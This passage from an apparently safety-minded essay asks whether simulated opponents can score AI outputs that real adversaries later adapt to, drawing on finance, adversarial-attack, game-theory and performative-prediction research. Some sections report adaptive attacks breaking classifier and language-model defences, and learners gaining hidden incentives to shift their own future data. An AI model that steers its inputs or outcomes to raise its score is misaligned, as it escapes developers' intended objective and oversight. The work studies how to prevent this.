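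Investors' behavior after publication supports this explanation. Before publication, short selling was higher in stocks with low predicted returns than in stocks with high predicted returns, by 0.14% of their shares. This difference roughly tripled after publication. The returns on a published predictor also began to move with those of other published predictors instead of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same funds were trading them all.

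However, returns stayed at about their pre-publication level for the first two years after publication, and most of the further fall came in the third and fourth years. McLean and Pontiff advise caution about these yearly figures, which are based on less data, but the delay suggests that a strategy can keep much of its value for some time after its opponents can read about it.

### How much of the fall was adaptation?

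Later studies mostly agree that returns fall by about half, but they disagree about the cause. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, note that the 26% estimate is compatible with anything from 0% to 46%. They prefer to estimate bias from the strength of the original evidence. Because many predictors had returns so large relative to their statistical error that they were unlikely to be due to luck, Chen and Zimmermann estimate from the distribution of these results that bias accounts for only 10% to 15% of published returns. If so, about 43 to 48 points of the 58% fall reflect a real change in the market.

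But a real change in the market may not be a response to publication. Computers and cheaper trading have made it easier to exploit any pattern, published or not. McLean and Pontiff tried to allow for this by comparing each predictor with the others in the same month. Returns were then 31% lower before publication and 53% lower afterwards, so the drop attributed to publication was about 22 percentage points instead of 32.

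Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) offer a more serious challenge in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts, without a theory of which would matter, and picked those that would have predicted returns during each published study's original sample. After the samples ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the ratios picked this way kept 51%. If investors traded a predictor's return away mainly because they had read about it, ratios that nobody had written about should have held up better.

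The dates also suggest a general change after 2004. The mined ratios that best predicted returns between 1963 and 1980 lost nothing on average between 1981 and 2004, but after 2004 they earned only about 40% of their original returns. When the researchers allowed for a change in all returns after 2004, most published predictors no longer showed a fall after their original sample periods, although this estimate is imprecise.

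These results make it hard to blame the decline in returns on the publication of any particular study, but they don't rule out a broader effect of publication. Many of the mined ratios resemble published predictors because they concern the same themes, such as investment and share issues, so investors who acted on the published research could have traded away the returns on both. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) attributes the poor recent returns of published strategies to both publication and cheaper trading. It finds that returns in larger stocks after 2005 were roughly 85% below those in all stocks before then, though part of that gap comes from leaving out the smallest companies.

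Results from other countries are easier to explain by adaptation. In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2018) tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets. In the United States, returns fell by 62% to 66% after publication. None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable fall, even though investors there had access to the same research. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading abroad kept away the investors who exploit such patterns. They also argue that the patterns must be largely real, since returns in the major foreign markets after the original samples ended were about two thirds as large as the original American returns.

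Linnainmaa and Roberts studied 36 American predictors based on accounting data and found that returns were about 60% lower both before and after the original sample period than during it. Investors could not have adapted to a study decades before it was written, so Linnainmaa and Roberts attribute the fall to overfitting. The patterns might also have been weaker in earlier decades because companies or markets were different, but their study is the best evidence that adaptation is not the main cause.

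Together, the studies support an adaptation loss of between very little and nearly half of the original return. This wide range matters more to a developer asking whether secrecy would preserve a strategy's value than to one who only wants to know how far to discount an old backtest. Adaptation loss excludes any general improvement in traders' skill, which would have happened even if nobody had used the strategy.

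With newer strategies, it is hard to tell whether returns fell because traders adapted or because market conditions changed. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) tracked trading based on TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, and found that its risk-adjusted returns declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The paper attributes the decline to the market absorbing the model's signals, but returns did not drop abruptly when either version of the model was published. This pattern fits gradual adaptation and changing market conditions equally well.

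*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* compares strategies' performance before and after launch and tests directly for the effect of competition. On average, performance did not fall more when firms launched many other strategies of the same type in the same year. It fell more when that type had done unusually well just before launch, which suggests that good timing had inflated the backtests.

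### Defences that had faced only known attacks

The evidence from computer security is much bleaker. An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, and often tested them on attacks that predated the defence. Those attacks are a fixed stand-in for a real attacker, who could study the defence before attacking.

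In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) designed attacks tailored to each of ten methods for spotting altered images, and got past all ten. Researchers then began to test their own defences against such **adaptive attacks**. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own work. Most of the language-model defences re-tested in 2025 also failed against attackers who adapted to them.

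About half of the value survived in the trading studies, but many of these defences kept almost none. One reason is that an attacker risks little by trying again on a classifier, while a trader who bets against a mispriced stock can lose money for months before the price corrects. Traders also have less incentive to continue as they adapt, because each purchase moves the price and leaves less profit for the next, whereas an attack that works usually keeps working until somebody changes the defence.

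The finance and security re-tests also measure different things. In the finance studies, real investors had years to respond and sometimes didn't. In the security studies, skilled researchers with full access to each defence tried to break it, so the results show what a determined opponent could do. Real attackers may not take the trouble if an easier target is available, but they have more reason to when the defence protects something valuable.

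### What makes the loss larger or faster

Adapting takes work, so opponents will do it only if they expect to benefit. Suppose preparing a counter to an output takes effort c, and the counter gains the opponent g each time the output appears. Preparing it is worthwhile if the opponent expects to meet the output more than c/g times in the future.

Suppose a prosecutor's office needs 60 hours to prepare a counter-demonstration to draft A, the closing argument built around a startling reconstruction, and that it cuts the chance of acquittal by 20 percentage points. If the office would spend up to 100 hours to turn one acquittal into a conviction, the counter-demonstration is worth 20 hours per trial, so the office should prepare it if it expects to face the argument in more than three further trials. If an AI system reuses the argument widely, the counter-demonstration is worth preparing almost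 everywhere, and offices can share the work.

**Visibility.** The prosecutors in this example can adapt only if they know what they will face. Lawyers give closing arguments in public, so anyone can study them. A company can hide its bidding rule or trading strategy, but Hardt and colleagues point out that secrets leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Secrecy also doesn't protect against rivals who find the same pattern on their own, which may be why the unpublished accounting ratios lost as much as the published predictors.

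Less value may be lost when adapting is expensive. McLean and Pontiff found that published predictors of stock returns kept higher returns when they involved stocks that are risky or expensive to trade. The same risks and costs may explain why returns did not reliably fall after publication outside the United States. In the admission example, raising the price of a book from 0.1 to 2 eliminated the loss.

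Stock returns attributed to risk do not appear to survive publication better than other returns. In theory they should, even when trading is cheap. If a group of stocks pays more because it is riskier, learning about the extra return gives a sensible investor no reason to buy until it disappears. But Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann found that returns fell by 71% for 36 predictors whose discoverers had explained them by risk, compared with 42% for the rest. The difference is only marginally significant. Either the explanations were wrong or the risks changed, so a developer should be wary of a theory that opponents have no reason to respond.

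**Time.** An opponent who would gain from adapting may still be too late. A sealed bid in a single auction is over before rivals learn what it was. With repeated use, the loss depends on how many uses come after the response. Suppose draft A wins acquittals 60% of the time until prosecutors have met it in ten trials, and 40% after that, while the plainer draft B goes from 58% to 55%. Over n trials, with n at least 10, their average acquittal rates are

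A: 0.60 − 0.20(n − 10)/n

B: 0.58 − 0.03(n − 10)/n

A does better over 11 trials and B does better over 12, so the best choice depends on how long opponents stay the same. This was also true in rock-paper-scissors, where always playing paper was worthwhile only if the opponent was more than 80% likely to stay the same.

The delay before opponents respond may be getting shorter. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) studied 72 published predictors and found that publication date best predicted how much a strategy would lose, with newer strategies losing more. The study suggests that academics may have searched harder for patterns in recent decades, or that investors may now move in faster after publication. If investors are moving faster, the two-year delay that McLean and Pontiff found in data ending in 2013 is too long an estimate for a strategy released today.

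## Can simulated opponents adapt or be updated without making the objective world-directed?

Scoring against a fixed simulated opponent will overrate many outputs that real opponents have time to study. Developers can let simulated opponents adapt to each output inside the simulation, or periodically update them with data from real use. Adaptation inside the simulation leaves the objective output-directed, but updating with real data may not, depending on how developers train the system between updates.

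### Adaptation inside the simulation

Suppose the law firm writes down a whole set M of simulated opponents and gives each draft the worst result it gets against any of them:

S_min(o) = min over b in M of E[u(o, b(o))]

With this **worst-case score** the opponents adapt, in the sense that each draft faces whichever member of M does it the most harm. Yet if the firm settles on M before training, the score is still a fixed function of the draft, and no real verdict can change it. The same is true of an opponent that learns during the simulation, provided that each draft meets a fresh copy. Whether opponents adapt is therefore a separate question from whether the objective concerns the world:

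| | Opponents ignore the output | Opponents adapt to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Real effects can't reach the score | A replay of last year's market orders | A simulated prosecutor who searches for the best rebuttal to each draft |
| Real effects can reach the score | A replay that developers refresh monthly with new orders | Real prosecutors |

The score depends heavily on M. Suppose a simulated prosecutor who has prepared for each of the earlier drafts cuts the acquittal rate to 50% for the startling draft A and 59% for the plainer draft B.

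| Opponents in M | Score of draft A | Score of draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Today's prosecutor | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Today's prosecutor and a prepared one | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Both prosecutors, plus a jury that always convicts | 0 | 0 |

Adding the prepared prosecutor leads the firm to choose the draft that lasts longer, but only if a person or a program finds the counter-demonstration. The score becomes useless if the firm adds a jury that convicts whatever it hears.

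In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, M can include every possible strategy. The worst-case score then equals the value of the game minus the output's exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move at random with equal probability gets the best worst-case score, but on average it wins nothing from a player who favours rock.

### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise for a developer who has a model of a rival poker program but suspects that the rival has since changed. The method has three steps:

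1. Record the rival's play and build a model from how often it takes each action in each kind of situation. The researchers usually recorded five million hands.
2. Change the game so that a hidden coin toss opens each hand. With probability p the rival has to play like the model, and otherwise it can play any way it likes.
3. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the changed game. The developer's half of it is a **restricted Nash response**.

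Setting p to 1 gives a best response to the model, and setting it to 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the mix of two thirds paper and one third rock is the restricted Nash response for any p between 2/3 and 8/9.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let v be the value of the original game and ε the exploitability of the response. In the changed game, the response earns

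p × (its payoff against the model) + (1 − p)(v − ε)

because a rival who is free to choose will play the most damaging reply. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε would earn at least v − ε when the rival is free. If it also earned more against the model, it would do better overall, and the response would not have been part of an equilibrium. So no strategy that is equally safe earns more against the model.

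Johanson and his co-authors tested this in two-player Texas Hold'em, choosing p so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table gives winnings in the same unit. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The averages cover eight programs, including the one the strategy targets.

| Program modelled | Best response, against it | Best response, average | Restricted Nash response, against it | Restricted Nash response, average |
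|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | +137 | −129 | +85 | +43 |
| A60 | +2,170 | −142 | +582 | +78 |
| A80 | +1,048 | −148 | +293 | +46 |
| S1399 | +118 | −11 | +112 | +58 |

The best responses won the most from their targets but did badly against other opponents. The restricted responses won less from their targets but made money on average, and they still did well when the opponent changed slightly. S1239 and S1399 are nearly identical programs, and the restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, only 6 less than the response built for S1239. For best responses, the same switch cut winnings from 106 to 75.

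However, a near-equilibrium program that did not model any opponent averaged +56, and three of the seven restricted responses averaged less. Modelling an opponent helps mainly when the developer expects to meet that opponent or a similar one.

The figure of 100 also comes from a simplified version of the game. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) points out that finding the worst case conventionally means going through the whole game tree. This form of poker has about 9 × 10^17 states, and the 2007 study used a version with 6.45 billion, so the responses may be more exploitable in the full game.

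Later work keeps the same basic idea. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* deals with models built from inaccurate or incomplete records. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) adapts the method to much larger games and calls some pure best-response methods "extremely brittle". *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) still starts from the hidden coin toss.

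### Growing a pool of opponents

A restricted Nash response needs a model of a particular rival. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) described **policy-space response oracles** (PSRO), a way to generate opponents without such a model. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a good response.

1. Start each player with a pool that contains one random strategy.
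2. Simulate every pairing and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture of strategies for each player, such as an equilibrium.
4. Train a new strategy for each player against frozen opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures.
5. Add the new strategies to the pools and repeat from step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, the pool starts with rock, then gains paper, then scissors. The equilibrium of the full pool is an even mix of the three, which no new strategy can beat. If step 3 instead put all the weight on the newest strategy, the process would cycle like the retrained player described earlier. *Digital Red Queen* also trained against past champions, but weighted them by a simpler rule.

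The researchers introduced **joint-policy correlation** to measure how far players overfit to their training partners. They trained pairs of agents several times from different random starting points, then swapped partners between pairs. One game was laser tag, in which players score by hitting each other with a beam in a maze. The table gives the two players' combined points on a small and a large map. The pool method was a faster approximation of PSRO with ten levels of opponents.

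| Map | Training | With own partner | With a stranger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Against each other | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Small | Pool | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Large | Against each other | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Large | Pool | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

Training against a pool lowered scores slightly with familiar partners and raised them greatly with unfamiliar ones. In two other games, which needed little coordination, players trained the ordinary way lost almost nothing when paired with unfamiliar partners. The measure adds both players' points together, so it is limited as evidence about competition because it doesn't show who would have won.

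The results in the table are for a mixture of strategies, but a lawyer delivers only one speech. With only the strategy from the top level, the losses were 14.7% on the small map and 11.8% on the large one, so a single strategy can keep most of the benefit.

In a small poker game, the pool methods earned more against fixed opponents than neural fictitious self-play did, but neural fictitious self-play eventually became harder to exploit. Restricted Nash responses involve the same trade-off between earning more against fixed opponents and being harder to exploit.

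Most versions of PSRO represent strategies as neural networks, which are hard to interpret. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) instead has a language model write each new strategy as a program, so a developer could check whether a simulated opponent wins by a method that a real one could use.

An opponent that adapts can also exploit the simulator. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained simulated drones to catch another drone that was learning to escape. The escaping drone soon learned to stay close to the arena walls because its pursuers avoided them, and the researchers had to penalise it for this. Without such corrections, a system may use its training to learn defences against tactics that exist only in the simulator.

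Gavin and Bronz's drones played half of their episodes against the latest opponent and half against a growing pool of frozen ones. The probability of meeting a given opponent from the pool was proportional to (1 − x)², where x is the learner's performance against it. An opponent against which the learner scored 0.2 would appear 64 times as often as one against which it scored 0.9. The researchers report that this made the drones' strategies more robust, though they tested the strategies only in simulation.

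### Testing against unfamiliar populations

Many competitive settings also call for some cooperation, and Melting Pot is a set of tests for these. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), developers train a population of agents in a familiar environment, and the test then mixes some of them with a background population they have never met. Melting Pot has 50 environments, 37 of which are not zero-sum, according to *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025).

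*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes tests set in a shared kitchen. In one, a single agent joins three unfamiliar agents that each try to do every job alone, and it has to recognize that they won't help. In another, an unfamiliar agent joins three that trained together, which tests whether their routine still works with a newcomer that doesn't know it.

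The background agents don't learn from the agents under test, so the result is a property of the population under test and can't depend on that population's effects in the world. The result is an average over particular unfamiliar agents, so it doesn't guarantee similar performance with others.

### Where the guarantee fails

Worst-case guarantees are strongest in two-player zero-sum games because equilibrium strategies there are interchangeable. As Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling note, if two pairs of strategies are both equilibria, either player can switch to their strategy from the other pair without changing the payoffs. A player can therefore use an equilibrium strategy without knowing which one the opponent has learned.

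With three players this can fail even when the game is zero-sum. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, and a player who differs from both of the others pays each of them 1. Everyone picking at random is an equilibrium, and so is everyone always picking heads. Each player averages zero in both. But a player who picks at random against two who always pick heads will pay 2 half the time, losing 1 a round on average. In a market with dozens of traders, an equilibrium strategy from a simulation may meet real traders who have settled into a different pattern. Lanctot and his co-authors warn that responding only to equilibrium strategies can overfit to one equilibrium in games of this kind.

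Bargaining has the same problem. Suppose two people each name the share of $10 that they want, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than $10. Demands of $7 and $3 are an equilibrium, and so are $4 and $6. But if the person asking for $7 meets the one asking for $6, both get nothing.

A worst-case score doesn't help here either, because the worst partner refuses everything. Scoring an offer by a simulated partner's best response would instead train the AI to make extreme demands. If a seller commits to demanding $9.99 of $10, the partner's best response is to take the remaining cent, but real people often reject such offers. In a zero-sum game the two methods agree, because the opponent's best response is also the worst case.

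The contest is between the two lawyers. Jurors are not opponents, since most of them want to reach the right verdict. A firm could score a draft against the most damaging reply a simulated prosecutor can find, while holding the simulated jury fixed. That would guard against a well-prepared prosecutor, but not against errors in the model of the jury.

Even in two-player games, a computed worst case is only the worst case the search found. If an attacker trained for a week fails, a longer search might still succeed, as the attacks on strong Go programs showed.

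### When repeated retraining settles

Simulated opponents can't use a tactic that is outside the simulation. If prosecutors invent such a tactic, the firm will learn about it only from real trials, and may want to refit its panel to those trials.

The theory of performative prediction describes what happens when developers keep doing this. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues study models that developers repeatedly refit to the data produced under the previous model:

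θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_t)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is its loss, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. A model is **performatively stable** if retraining leaves it unchanged.

Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum rate at which that slope rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If the model changes by a distance d, the new data shift the slope by at most βεd, so the retrained model moves by at most βεd/γ. When ε is less than γ/β, each move is smaller than the one before, and retraining settles on a single stable model.

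In the oracle experiment described earlier, a company that would have earned 6 instead earns 4.2 plus 60% of whatever figure the forecaster publishes. The sensitivity of 0.6 is below γ/β, which is 1 for squared error, so retraining should settle. A forecaster who first publishes 6 and then republishes each observed profit sees profits of 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, approaching 10.5. If the 60% were 120%, the forecasts would grow without limit.

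Competitive responses can make retraining cycle forever. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

The theorem also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fails when prosecutors respond differently to an argument in the eleventh trial than in the first. Large neural networks generally don't have strongly convex losses in their parameters either, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't carry over to language models, though it is still a guide to what helps.

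Retraining is more stable when some of the data don't react to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share α of the data doesn't depend on the model, the sensitivity limit rises to γ/((1 − α)β), so the limit doubles when α is one half. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) combines retraining with worst-case scoring by refitting the model to the worst data within a set around the data the last model produced.

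### A stable model need not be a good one

The school whose threshold of 50 books led unqualified families to buy up to 19 books each could learn afterward who was qualified and refit its rule each year. At first, 19 unqualified children and one qualified child report exactly 50 books, so the school raises the threshold to 51. Families respond, and the school raises it again. When the threshold reaches 59, ten unqualified and ten qualified children report exactly that number. Raising it again no longer looks like an improvement, so the school stops with ten mistakes. If the school had worked out how families would respond, it could have gone straight to 69 and made none.

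Retraining can even settle on the model with the highest possible loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem where this happens. With γ and β equal to 1 and a sensitivity of 0.75, the loss after people respond is −0.25θ², where θ lies between −1 and 1. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. If θ starts at 1, where the loss is lowest, the loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then to −0.08, and approaches its maximum of zero.

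Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when people's sensitivity to the model is low enough relative to the other quantities in the bound, so a large gap between them requires a fairly strong response. Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how people respond and then optimising against that estimate. For the firm, that would mean building a simulated prosecutor who adapts.

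But the best model in this theory may be one that developers don't want. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. If the base chance of heads is 70% and the forecast has moderate influence, the stable forecast is 75%, which makes the chance of heads exactly 75%. The forecast with the lowest loss is 83%, which raises the chance to only 77%. This forecast is wrong, but its expected squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable. Minimizing the loss over all possible forecasts therefore rewards influence over the outcome, whereas each round of ordinary retraining takes the last round's data as given.

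### How refreshing can restore the incentive

In the earlier example of a panel refitted every month, call the January panel b₁ and the February panel b₂(o₁), since it depends on the January draft o₁. The total score over both months is

S = u(o₁, b₁) + u(o₂, b₂(o₁))

Suppose an ordinary draft would score 0.62 in both January and February. A second draft would score 0.60 in January, but would make real jurors more lenient and so raise February's score to 0.68. A system that maximises each month's score separately would choose the ordinary draft, for a total of 1.24. A system that maximises the total would choose the second draft, for 1.28. Its objective is partly world-directed, even though simulated jurors give every score.

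*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* shows that solving this by optimising one period at a time is harder than it seems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean changes that a learning system causes in its own future data. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and adds one point in the next round. The designers set the agent to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should always defect.

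With standard training, the agent almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but the replacement step favoured agents whose earlier moves had set up a good round.

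One common training method, Q-learning, failed without any selection between learners. In three of five runs, an agent trained this way kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to experience cooperation just after it had cooperated, and so overestimated the value of cooperating.

The researchers also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed readers' interests and how often they came back. Population-based training improved the recommendations' accuracy faster, but it also changed the readership faster and by more. The extra change appeared only among learners with over 60% accuracy. A stronger system could therefore show this behaviour even if tests of a weaker one found no sign of it.

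### Training arrangements that avoid it

The safest way to refresh a panel is to use data that the system couldn't have affected. The firm could have people write the closing arguments in a random tenth of its cases and refit the panel only to those trials. This works like the erasures in the oracle design, except that these trials still produce a speech and a verdict. Some influence may remain, because jurors in those trials may have read about the others. The firm also gets no direct evidence of how prosecutors answer the system's drafts.

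If the firm does use affected trials, it can still score each draft once, against a panel frozen beforehand, and never give credit for later scores. It also has to be careful about its own decisions, because a manager who tries several training methods for a year and keeps the one with the highest average score is doing population-based training by hand. To avoid this, the firm could compare methods on a panel that it doesn't refresh.

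Krueger and his co-authors tested another remedy, **context swapping**, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner mostly encounters the effects of other learners' actions. A firm could train one system per county and rotate the systems before every refresh. In the simple tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly its normal level, though cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. It did not work well in the simulated news service. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which would be doubtful for neighbouring counties.

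Under any of these arrangements, the drafts can still change jurors by accident. If that happens, the refitted panel will reflect the change, and later drafts may reinforce it even though no system gains by causing it.

### Does competition favour live results?

A firm that follows these rules gives up information that a less careful rival could use. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that systems which act and learn from the results will beat those that only give advice. Speed is one reason. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect. An adaptive experiment can often use a fraction of the trials that a fixed one needs. His commercial example is YouTube, which replaced a system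 for predicting the next video with one that uses reinforcement learning.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It similarly says that today's AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and doing so makes business sense.

One reply is that language models get most of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, and that training them to act adds comparatively little. Another is that choosing what to learn from gives a system far less independence than full autonomy. High-frequency trading programs, for example, run without a person approving each trade but have tight limits on what they can do.

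Much of Branwen's argument about learning is also compatible with an output-directed objective. Without any data from deployment, a system can choose which simulated opponents to practise against, run more trials where it is unsure, and search for its own weaknesses. Only the part of the argument that depends on seeing real results counts against using simulated opponents.

Real results are much more useful for some tasks than for others. A firm would need about 1,500 trials of each of two closing arguments to have an 80% chance of detecting that one wins 60% of the time and the other 55%. Most firms will never have that many, so a rival who trains on verdicts gains little. An advertising platform can run that many auctions in minutes. The pressure to learn from live results is therefore strongest in advertising, trading and recommendation, where one system can also affect large numbers of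 people quickly. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the move to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

Firms can also use live results to choose among fixed options. Johanson and his co-authors built a poker player that held four frozen restricted Nash responses and chose among them by their winnings during each match. It won more than the near-equilibrium program against two opponents that had not been used in its design. A law firm could similarly take four drafts that its lawyers have approved and use a simple rule to favour whichever wins more acquittals. That rule would be world-directed, but it could only choose among texts that people had already read. The drafting system would have no incentive to influence the choice as long as the firm kept the results out of the system's training.
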